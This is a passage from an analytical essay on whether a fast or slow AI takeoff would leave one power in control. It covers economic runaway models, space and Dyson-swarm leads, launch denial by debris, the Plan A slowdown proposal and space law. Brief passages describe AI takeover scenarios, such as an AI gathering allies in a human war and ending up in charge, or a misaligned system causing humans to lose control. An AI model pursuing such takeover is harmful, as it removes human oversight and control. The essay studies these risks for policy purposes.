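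Suppose a rival reaches its own crossover six months after the leader and follows the same path. At that point the leader's AI is only 1.7 times as capable as the rival's, but by the time the leader completes the thousandfold gain, it is about 260 times as capable. So a takeoff three times as long as the lead could still produce a very large gap. This result depends on improvement getting easier throughout the takeoff, which physical limits must eventually prevent.

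Before the crossover, the leader has less of an advantage. KatjaGrace (2014) pointed out that most of the leader's improvement at that stage comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving about as fast. The point appears in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter.

### Leaks, imitation and close rivals

The calculations above assume that the rival stays six months behind. But if the whole field speeds up, rivals also catch up sooner. When everyone works ten times as fast, ideas that used to take three years take less than four months. Bostrom compared the leader to a cyclist who reaches the top of a hill first and speeds away down the other side. The comparison fits a project that improves mainly through its own AI, but it fits less well if projects learn mostly from one another.

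So far, rivals in AI have learned a great deal from one another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite US limits on chip exports. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a plain-language summary of research at RAND, a policy institute, notes that many people took this as a sign that those behind in AI would always catch up. It also warns that rivals could have equally good AI and still end up with very unequal economies.

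A year later the leading companies still worried about one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as saying in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. A company with a decisive lead could slow down without its rivals' agreement.

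Faster AI progress could make the same lead matter much more. In the full RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) draws on estimates that better software doubles the effective computing power behind AI about every six months. If AI took over AI research, the doubling time might fall to one or two months. A six-month lead would then mean 8 to 64 times as much effective computing power, rather than twice as much.

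*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a reason to expect such a speed-up. They estimate that if current trends last until AI contributes as much to research as humans do, AI's contribution will keep growing at least 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

Automation might also make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that once AIs do the research, no human will know anything worth leaking and no human spy will be able to join the team. The commenter also expected a more advanced AI project to be much harder to hack. On this view, a head start of years, or perhaps months, could let even a small country outgrow everybody else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

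### Would the leader be able and willing to take over?

A project far ahead of other AI projects can still be small compared with the rest of the world. In the discussion of *Superintelligence*, Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive. It would produce as much as ten trillion dollars could buy today, about a tenth of world output. If it became only 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

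Another reader replied that a project need only overpower those forces, not outproduce everyone. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to seize theirs. He also expected the world to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. He worried more about a sudden change in which resources matter. If research ability unexpectedly became the most valuable resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

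Readers also argued about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred soldiers defeated states of millions. Sceptics pointed out that the Spanish had help from disease and many local allies. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, and that it might advise one side in a human war and be in charge when the war ended.

A leader may also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and never tried to conquer the Soviet Union. One reader thought the United States could have dominated the world. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and industry to Germany. A third pointed to Bostrom's argument that a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, while an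 AI that wanted to control the whole reachable universe might accept it.

Bostrom expected governments to take over any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and he expected powerful states to steal or destroy such projects abroad. So even if a small company makes the breakthrough, a country may end up with it.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

A slow takeoff could also leave one power in charge. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued for this by analogy with historical cases. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), described how it could happen without an attack on anyone.

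Two economies that both grow by 3% a year keep the same relative size for ever. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output and still more workers. The growth rate then rises as the economy gets larger, so the bigger economy also grows faster. In Davidson's model, output after t years is

Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

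where Y<sub>0</sub> is output at the start and k measures how strongly output speeds up growth. Suppose one country produces 60% of the world's output and begins by growing at 6% a year, while the rest of the world together begins at 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

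By the last row, the leader's economy is doubling in about a month. Two months later the formula gives infinite output, so it applies only until some limit slows growth. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

The leader must also start with more than half of the world's output. The United States has about a quarter, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. But Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

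No country makes everything it needs, and the supply chain for computer chips alone runs through many countries. But if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, the leading country would keep its share of world output. It could also reduce trade gradually. When its economy doubles every few months, a temporary loss may seem worth accepting for lasting dominance.

Members of a dominant bloc might worry that some of their partners will eventually leave them behind too. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

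### How much copying would keep rivals in the race?

Davidson is least sure whether rivals could copy the leader's technology. Countries that are behind can often grow faster than the leader because they don't have to invent everything themselves.

One way to add copying to the model is to assume that the others close a fixed part of the gap between their growth rate and the leader's. The next table again starts with the leader at 60%. The middle column is for ten-thousandfold growth in the leader's output, because humanity uses about 0.01% as much energy as sunlight brings to Earth. The last column is based on MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that the extra energy available in space is more than a billion times what sunlight brings to Earth.

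| Part of the growth gap closed by copying | Leader's share after ten-thousandfold growth | Leader's share after ten-trillionfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | Almost 100% |
| Half | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 69% | 92% |
| All | 60% | 60% |

Copying preserves a balance of power only if it is nearly complete. If the other powers close half of their gap with the leader, they do little more than delay its victory. Closing 90% keeps them able to compete on Earth, but not if growth continues into space.

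Davidson expects a lot of copying unless a government works hard to prevent it. Suppose American companies have the best AI, while most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. The companies will earn the most by selling advice to, say, German manufacturers, who will build the new robots in Germany, and those robots will build the next generation there. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid very profitable sales and perhaps lose business to China.

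It would also have to make its own citizens and other democracies poorer, which many Americans would oppose. Davidson therefore thinks the attempt is most likely to come from an alliance that shuts out authoritarian countries, or from a small group that has taken power in a coup and uses obedient AIs to run the state.

A single company could prevent copying more easily because it can coordinate its own staff. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more factories and machines than everyone else. Davidson values the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would pass that total in nine months. With one doubling a year, his estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would need almost nine years. Rivals could build equally good AI in that time. Davidson later came to think faster doubling was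 more plausible, because AI research might accelerate sharply before the factories began to multiply.

### When does a temporary lead grow?

Sytsma built a model of two competing economies to find out when a lead fades and when it feeds on itself. The leader may have better AI, and it may also use AI more widely. Left alone, both advantages shrink as the other side catches up. But wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI attracts more use. If computing hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the gap grows when

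β × ρ > a × b

Here β is how strongly use affects quality, and ρ is how strongly quality affects use. On its own, a lead in quality would fade at rate a, and a lead in use at rate b.

Suppose the lead in quality fades by 15% a year and the lead in use by 20%, which makes the right-hand side 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the rival catches up. If both are 0.2, the product is 0.04 and the lead grows without limit, even without a sudden jump in ability. Hardware shortages can have a similar effect, because the leader can spend its higher income on more computers and learn more by using them.

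This makes a slow takeoff a less reliable route to a balance of power than Bostrom's comparison suggests. But Sytsma had no historical evidence for the sizes of β and ρ, and let each range from 0 to 1. The simulations can therefore show which conditions favour dominance, but not how likely dominance is. They also suggest that a rival should act early, because the same effort achieves much less once the gap is wide.

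### How space could make a lead permanent

A country with better technology may lose its lead when invention slows and other countries catch up. It can preserve its advantage by using the lead to take territory. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which used superior weapons to expand about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia kept most of that land through several revolutions, which is partly why it is still a major power.

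Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country temporarily produces 90% of world output and claims 90% of the Solar System's resources, it will keep about 90% of everything even if its share of Earth's economy later falls to a third. It could do this without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. Davidson thinks it is much less clear whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 60% of space. Other countries would have every reason to stop it, unless being first brought some special advantage.

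Jordan Stone believes that a fast takeoff or a lead in space industry might leave one power in charge. He argues that one power could gain control of the long-term future at any of three stages, by dominating Earth, the Solar System, or the galaxy. He guesses that the outcome is about 70% settled in the first stage and 30% in the second, with almost nothing left for the third. Whoever controls most of the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving for the stars.

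An early start is an advantage in the second stage because a Dyson swarm can power its own expansion. In Stone's calculations, the first array of collectors grows about eightyfold in four years, so a rival who noticed a $500 million project after four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The leader might also build closer to the Sun and shade rivals' collectors. Stone expects somebody could begin such a swarm between 2035 and 2060.

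Kokotajlo disagreed with this in the comments. He argued that anyone with machines that can copy themselves in space could also use them on Earth, so all the advanced powers would already be expanding as fast as they could. He agreed that a one-year delay would be decisive, so he concluded that no power with the technology would allow one. Stone replied that a weaker power might still win by turning to space while the leader concentrated on Earth.

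Davidson raised a different doubt. Earth has room for so much growth, he suggested, that the contest might be over before space mattered. The table on copying supports him if rivals can copy little of the leader's advantage, because the leader then has nearly everything before it needs to leave Earth. If rivals can copy 90% of that advantage, the extra growth in space determines whether a rival is strong or weak.

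Stone also suggested that a company could disguise the start of a swarm as asteroid mining, although he was only about 20% sure that anyone could succeed. Another commenter found the idea absurd, arguing that today's research on space mining is as far from a self-copying factory as a medieval blacksmith is from a modern car plant, and that a programme larger than Apollo would be hard to hide.

### The space industry in 2026

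Space industry is still in its early stages. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse estimates that rockets carried about 2,000 tonnes of payload to orbit in 2024, and that launches grow by roughly 30% a year. At that rate, rockets would carry about 3,400 tonnes in 2026.

More than 11,000 working satellites now orbit the Earth.

Computing may be the next large use of space. SpaceX has filed for permission to launch a million satellites for that purpose, according to an interview published as *The Wrong Stuff*. At the 2024 rate of about 3,000 new objects a year, the world would take more than three centuries to launch that many, or about 18 years if the rate grew by 30% a year. Stone notes that Google has its own orbital data centre project, and that Elon Musk has interests in rockets, AI and solar panels. One owner could therefore gain a lead in both AI and space.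 But these satellites would be built on Earth and could not build others, so even a million of them would not start the runaway growth that Stone describes.

### Could the leader shut everyone else out?

Moorhouse examined one way a power could keep its rivals on Earth. It could set up a self-sustaining base in space, then fill low orbits with debris. At orbital speed, a grain a millimetre across can wreck a spacecraft, and it is too small to track.

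A rocket leaving Earth spends only about eight minutes in the region crowded with debris, so today's debris would destroy about one launch in two million. Moorhouse's pessimistic estimate is that 78% of launches would get through even after a severe chain reaction of collisions between satellites. Somebody would have to launch debris on purpose to close the route.

If every grain were the ideal size and every hit fatal, Moorhouse's formula gives an average of 1.7 hits per rocket for each 10,000 tonnes of debris. A rocket's chance of escaping every hit falls exponentially as that average rises. At an average of ten hits, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of one rocket getting through. Reaching that average would require roughly 59,000 tonnes of debris. (The essay gives 6,000, apparently through a slip in converting kilograms to tonnes.) Launching that much would take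 about 400 flights of SpaceX's Starship and cost around $59 billion at $1,000 a kilogram, though Moorhouse expects launch prices to fall by about 98% in 15 years.

Shields would help the rockets get through. A thin outer sheet can shatter a fast grain into a cloud, which a wall behind the sheet then stops. Moorhouse calculates that an aluminium wall about two thirds of a centimetre thick would be enough for a grain one centimetre across, and rocket tanks are already almost that thick. If shields stopped 99% of the grains, nine in ten rockets would survive the 59,000 tonnes of debris. The attacker would need a hundred times as much debris to close the route again, and would have to keep replacing what fell back to Earth.

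Other countries would also see the launches and could bomb the launch sites or rush their own craft into space. Moorhouse points out that a power able to defeat all those countries on Earth would hardly need the debris. Throwing rock from the Moon takes less energy, but loose sand would not settle into a low orbit unless something slowed it down.

In the comments on *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse said the danger was much smaller than he had feared, and that other ways to block launches might work much better. His essay leaves out sabotage, missiles fired at climbing rockets, and weapons in orbit. A power with a large lead in AI might be good at all of these.

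### Which comes first?

A single power could take control of Earth before anyone has much industry in space. The case for a fast takeoff depends on this order of events, which is most likely if AI improves mainly through its own research and the leader is willing to use force. The same could happen in a slower takeoff if the leader kept its technology to itself. Faster progress makes an early singleton more likely, but by less than Bostrom's simple comparison implies.

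If rivals copy well enough to stay in the race on Earth, a lead in space could decide it later. The singleton would then form after powerful space technology existed, contrary to the aim of the original argument. But this need not waste much, because a contest within the Solar System can use up only one star's worth of resources. The winner might still be in time to prevent a race for the galaxies.

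The third possibility is that no power ever gains control. Rivals might copy nearly all of the leader's technology, or governments might agree on shares of the Solar System before anyone could seize it. Several powers would then become able to launch probes at about the same time.

Even a huge lead in space would not by itself make the leading power a singleton. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a rival with 1% of a complete Dyson swarm would need just 25 days to launch fusion probes to every galaxy the probes could reach. A power that held the other 99% would have to use its strength to stop that launch before the rival had any reason to hurry.

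## Do cosmic stakes favour a fast takeoff or a slow one?

A commenter on *Relativistic Colonization* wanted a singleton to form before anyone had powerful space technology, and thought this might be a reason to hope for a fast takeoff. But the speed of takeoff would also affect other things. People who discuss speeding up or slowing down AI also often conflate three questions: when takeoff starts, how long it lasts, and how many powers emerge from it.

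A slow takeoff could come early and a fast one late. AI might reach human level next year and take 15 years to go far beyond it, or it might reach human level in 2060 and go far beyond it within a week. Either takeoff could end with one power or several. A project with a very long lead could go slowly and still finish alone, and a fast takeoff could leave several powers in charge if rivals stole the leader's software just before it began.

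The worry about a wasteful race to settle space arises from having several powers, so it supports a fast takeoff only as a way of getting a single power. It gives no reason for takeoff to start soon.

### What waiting costs

Someone might still want an early start because resources go to waste in the meantime. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates the loss in possible human lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If machines could get 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second out of each star, and running a human mind takes 10<sup>17</sup>, the supercluster could run 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay loses about 10<sup>29</sup> possible lives. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

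Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. Any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. Waiting therefore loses a tiny share of the total, whereas an existential catastrophe, which wipes out Earth-originating life or permanently ruins its prospects, loses nearly all of it. Bostrom reckoned that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years (1% of a billion years).

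At Ord's rate of about one part in five billion a year, a ten-year delay would put only 30 to 40 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach, or about one part in 500 million. A star like the Sun would also emit about a billionth of its lifetime's light in ten years. Together, these losses come to about three parts in a billion. The delay would make up for them if it raised the chance of a good future from 50% to 50.0000002%.

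Other dangers are a much stronger reason to avoid delay than the loss of galaxies is. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the things that AI might save us from. If these have a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation, and safe superintelligence would remove the danger, then waiting ten years would lose about 1% of the future's expected value. That is some three million times as much as the lost galaxies and starlight. Alexander thinks this consideration alone would justify delaying AI for decades, but not for centuries.

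### Hurrying for the sake of people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, so some 620 million would die during a ten-year delay, many of them from causes that advanced medicine might have prevented. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom recognised that these deaths matter a great deal on a "person-affecting" view, which gives moral weight mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway. Someone with this view has to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that hastily developed technology kills them.

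*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) weighs the risk that superintelligence kills everyone against the years of life it could add. In the simplest case, people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, more than the current 40.

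The best policy in the models is more cautious once people can wait for AI to get safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research would speed up sharply once researchers had the finished system to work with, and would later bring diminishing returns. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to finish the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

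Even this argument for urgency supports an early start followed by a deliberate pause, which is different from a fast takeoff. It is also hard to combine with the argument about wasted galaxies, because a race for the galaxies matters most to people who care about the enormous number of lives that might exist later, and by their standards ten years is almost nothing. Bostrom leaves their point of view for future work. The two arguments fit together only for someone who expects people alive now to use the galaxies themselves. In 2003 Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%.

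### What a fast takeoff leaves too little time for

A shorter takeoff leaves less time to align AI, that is, to make sure it pursues the aims people meant it to have. Researchers might need a year to understand a flaw in a system. If the takeoff lasted three months, much stronger systems would replace that one before the researchers understood the flaw. If the flaw caused humans to lose control, the result might well be a singleton, but one whose values nobody had chosen.

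A fast takeoff also makes it harder to prevent a seizure of power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes how a small group might use AI to take over a democracy. The systems could be loyal to one leader instead of to the state's institutions, or have loyalties that nobody could detect. Or the group might be the only one with access to AI that is good at strategy or cyberwarfare. A government could protect itself by buying military AI from several suppliers, testing it thoroughly and having more than one branch of the state supervise it, but a takeoff of a few weeks would be too short to do all of that.

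Countries need time to negotiate, too. Forethought suggests that the United States could promise to share power and wealth after building superintelligence, in return for China letting it go first. It argues that having 80% of a very large pie is much better for a country than an 80% chance of the whole pie. China would want proof that the promise was binding, and the United States would want to verify that China had stopped.

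Forethought therefore favours slowing the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI improves AI and each advance speeds up the next. This would delay many hard-to-reverse decisions at once. Forethought concedes that a slowdown may not be feasible. If AI doubled in ability every month, a country that broke an agreement to slow down would have AI eight times as capable if it went unnoticed for three months, but only 1.4 times as capable if its rival noticed after two weeks. Software research is also hard to police. But Forethought expects spies to discover most cheating, and doubts that either country's leaders would welcome an economy that doubled every six months, because people in power have the most to lose from upheaval.

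Some of the methods it suggests need no treaty. A country far ahead of its rivals could go more slowly. It could leave its computer chips divided among several companies, since pooling them would roughly triple the size of the largest training runs, and it could keep people involved in important decisions. Countries could also agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year.

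A country with such a lead might end up as the single power even after a slow takeoff. Forethought warns that plans with a single leader increase the risk of autocracy, and prefers a leading country with several AI companies and strong safeguards, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a project that includes the whole world.

### A plan to take ten more years

The most detailed proposal for slowing down is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Takeoff would therefore last longer as well as end later. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* favours a peaceful,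 multipolar world that shares the benefits of AI widely, which is nearly the opposite of hoping for a fast takeoff and a singleton.

Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so the two governments would control where new ones go. They would also find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. In the early 2030s they would raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as able as the most brilliant humans, and keep these in secure data centres while they worked on aligning stronger ones.

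Growth under Plan A would still be so fast that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Such growth could itself put one country in charge. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. Plan A therefore confines the fastest-growing industries to zones that all parties can monitor.

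The paper also gives reasons not to go even more slowly. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse. Russia and the United States, for example, let New START, which limited their nuclear weapons, expire in 2026. A secret project might also be able to start its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade, using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. And as chips and software improve, a dangerous AI may eventually need so little hardware that nobody could find it.

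Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous research until it can proceed without risking catastrophe, while still allowing existing safe uses of AI.

### Would the plan hold?

Many critics doubt that the two governments would ever sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China may not think it needs a deal. Its AI models are perhaps eight months behind, but it leads in batteries, electricity, robots and much else.

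The same essay points out that each country could destroy the other's computing, yet the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In the scenario, the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show clearly that missiles are coming. There would be no such signal for dangerous AI, and experts would disagree. The essay also objects that governments could read almost everything people did with AI. The authors replied that improvised bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and that surveillance would probably be worse if countries raced in secret.

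Other critics doubt that the plan would keep takeoff slow. A commenter on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thought that millions of AIs as good as the best human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years despite the treaty. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the plan holds back software while the world keeps building hardware. If control then failed, the improved software would have far more hardware to run on, and the intelligence explosion could be ten times as fast, shortening a one-year transition to five weeks. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let software improve, and guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

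If the plan worked, a slow takeoff might still eventually replace a multipolar world with a single power, by treaty. In Alexander's account, governments would eventually give well-aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, while people kept deciding ordinary policy. If those AIs also enforced an agreement that no country could break, the result would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

### How much extra risk is one power worth?

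A simple calculation can show how much safety would be worth giving up for a better chance of avoiding a race. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Call an outcome survivable if humanity comes through takeoff without a catastrophe that destroys its prospects. Given that, let a single power be worth 0.30 of the best possible future, as in the earlier comparison of one power with many. Many powers are worth 0.30(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share of resources they waste by racing. Suppose the chance of ending up with one power is 0.8 after a fast takeoff and 0.3 after a slow one. If *F* and *S* are the chances of a survivable outcome after a fast and a slow takeoff, the expected values are

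fast: *F* × 0.30 × (1 − 0.2*w*)

slow: *S* × 0.30 × (1 − 0.7*w*)

The 0.30 cancels. A fast takeoff is better only if it lowers the chance of a survivable outcome, in relative terms, by less than

0.5*w* / (1 − 0.2*w*)

| Resources wasted by a race | Largest fall in the chance of survival that a fast takeoff can justify | Chance of survival a fast takeoff needs, if a slow one has 80% |
|---|---|---|
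| 1% | 0.5% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 71.7% |
| 90% | 55% | 36.1% |

With 1% waste, a fast takeoff's risk of catastrophe (last column) can rise only from 20% to 20.4% before a slow takeoff is better. With 20% waste, a slow takeoff would still be better if it halved a 20% risk, because the chance of survival would then be 90%, and the fast takeoff's 80% is 11% lower in relative terms. With 90% waste, avoiding the race matters so much that a slow takeoff would be better only if a fast one had at least a 55% chance of catastrophe.

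The answer therefore depends mostly on how much a race would waste. Sandberg's figures for settlers who fly directly to distant galaxies put the waste as low as one part in 10<sup>14</sup>, in which case almost any gain in safety would outweigh it. But someone unsure about the physics should average the waste across the possibilities. If there is a 30% chance that a race wastes 90% and a 70% chance that it wastes nothing, the average is 27%, which would justify a relative fall of about 14% in the chance of survival. Even a 10% chance of a race that wastes 90% would justify a fall of nearly 5%. So someone who thinks Hanson's race is unlikely can still have a reason to accept some extra risk for a singleton.

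### Which assumptions would reverse the answer?

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Each entry is again the largest relative fall in the chance of survival at which a fast takeoff is still worth choosing over a slow one. "None" means the slow takeoff is better even if both are equally safe.

| Changed assumption | 1% waste | 20% waste | 90% waste |
|---|---|---|---|
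| No change | 0.5% | 10% | 55% |
| Chance of one power is 0.6 after a fast takeoff and 0.4 after a slow one | 0.2% | 4% | 28% |
| After a slow takeoff, many powers have an even chance of agreeing not to race | 0.15% | 3% | 16% |
| A single power that emerges from a fast takeoff is worth 0.25 | None | None | 46% |
| Many powers gain from trade | None | None | 51% |
| Many powers trade but also carry out threats | 12% | 21% | 57% |

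The second row reflects the earlier doubts about whether speed decides who is in charge. If a slow takeoff gave a more than 80% chance of one power, perhaps through a binding treaty, avoiding waste would become a reason to go slowly.

The fourth row accounts for how a fast takeoff might produce its winner. Someone who seizes power before others have time to react may be less likely to have good values than a winner who emerges after years of argument and bargaining. With 20% waste, the advantage of a fast takeoff disappears once the value of its single power falls from 0.30 to about 0.26. With 1% waste, a fall to 0.298 is enough.

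The last two rows use the earlier assumptions about trade and threats between powers with different values. Trade makes a future with many powers more attractive, so a slow takeoff is better unless the race is very wasteful. Threats make that future less attractive. If they are common and cruel, a fast takeoff could be worth a 12% fall in the chance of survival, even when racing wastes almost nothing.

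All these figures are based on the assumption that a slow takeoff is safer, which depends on whether people can keep it slow. Suppose a plan like the AI Futures Project's gives a 90% chance of survival if it holds, but only 60% if it collapses into a faster and less controlled takeoff. If a fast takeoff without any such plan gives an 80% chance, trying to go slowly is safer only if the plan's chance of collapse is below one in three. At a 30% chance of collapse, the slow route gives an 81% chance of survival, compared with 80% for the fast one. A race that wasted 20% would then be enough reason to prefer the fast takeoff, but a race that wasted 1% would not.

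## What could be agreed before anyone can settle the stars?

If rival powers had even a 50% chance of agreeing not to race, most of the case for a fast takeoff would disappear. Their chances depend partly on when they try, because it may eventually become impossible to make distant settlers keep an agreement.

### When defectors get out of reach

In the 2008 chapter on frontier life, Hanson described a "crucial era" that begins when competing groups first become able to settle other stars. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, people who leave against the rules can expect richer, better-equipped pursuers to overrun them later. Once growth and innovation slow, the pursuers no longer have better ships than the people they chase. When enough settlers with different aims are far enough away, neither threats nor rewards from the centre can change what they do.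 Long-range weapons don't help the centre much, because a distant target can dodge.

Sandberg's rule for overtaking shows how much time the centre might have. A pursuer arrives first if the defector's head start is shorter than the difference between their travel times. The table gives the longest head start a pursuer can make up.

| Destination | Distance, in light years | Defector at 80% of light speed, pursuer at 99% | Defector at 99%, pursuer at 99.9% | Both at 99% |
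|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | 1 year | 2 weeks | None |
| Far side of the Milky Way | 75,000 | 18,000 years | 680 years | None |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 600,000 years | 23,000 years | None |

If defence is as easy as Hanson assumes, the pursuers only need to arrive first, because they can then hold the territory against the defector. A much richer centre could also use its resources to send faster probes, even after innovation had ended, unless the defector was already flying as fast as a probe can survive.

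The last column complicates delay. Forethought suggests holding back expansion until technology is nearly mature, so that people know which disasters are physically possible. But by then, nobody may be able to overtake a defector who has already launched. A rule would therefore have to prevent launches rather than punish them, and be in force before technology matured.

That could happen quickly. Hanson thought the economy might start doubling every two weeks sometime this century. If energy use kept pace, it would grow from today's level to the Sun's total output in less than two years.

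### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Rivals may also accept fairer terms early on. Suppose two powers compete for a prize worth 100, and one of them will turn out to need only a tenth of the resources the other needs for the same effort. In the contest model, the stronger power gains about 83, net of the resources it uses, and the weaker one gains less than 1. Before they know which will be stronger, each expects about 42, so both would do better with an even split, which gives each 50.

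Once they know, the stronger power will refuse anything below 83. It might still accept a split of 90 to 10, because the contest would use up 17. In Sandberg's version of the race, where the richer side wins everything and the poorer side gives up, the stronger power has almost no reason to bargain.

Today's powers already know something about who is ahead. According to Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The episode covers whether the country could use that lead to keep its rivals out of space, and how they might fight back by jamming, hacking or striking launch sites. It also covers whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to do that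 but not to use them.

China might pull ahead on Earth despite an American lead in rockets if Chinese industry began to grow very fast. Davidson and Parrack consider whether American strength in space could compensate. If each country fears losing a different part of the race, both have something to trade, and the episode presents launch capacity as one factor that could shape a grand bargain between them.

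### What existing law covers

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds more than a hundred states, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty bars states from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The ban has no distance limit, so it applies to a planet around another star as much as to the Moon. States must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, although *Influencing United Nations space governance* notes that current rules give those companies little guidance.

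Lawyers disagree about whether mining a celestial body counts as appropriating it. Some argue that a mining company no more appropriates the Moon than a fishing boat appropriates the ocean, while others argue that removing the material is itself appropriation. The United States adopted the first view in a 2015 law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

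The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, express the same view. Carnegie Council's *Space diplomacy* treats the Accords as a US-led update to the treaty, with more than 50 signatories. China and Russia have not signed, and O'Brien notes that they are inviting partners to join a lunar research station of their own. The Accords cover the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, but not other stars.

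The older Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle the question of resources in advance. Its members promised to set up an international system for mining once mining was about to become feasible. The agreement applies only within the Solar System. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and none of the three leading space powers has joined.

National claims have recently become bolder. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026) reported that the US president had asserted a right to develop and settle the Solar System under US law. The Outer Space Treaty lets a state keep jurisdiction over its own craft and crews, so American settlers could live under American law, but the treaty doesn't let the United States own the land they settle. A state can leave the treaty with a year's notice, however, and in a fast takeoff the whole contest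 could be over in less than a year.

Writing new law is slow. A United Nations working group has until 2027 to assess whether space mining needs further rules, and according to O'Brien's summary, its mandate is only to collect information and weigh the benefits. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) found broad agreement on modest matters such as removing debris and avoiding collisions between satellites, but no workable way to turn even that agreement into binding law.

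### What it leaves open

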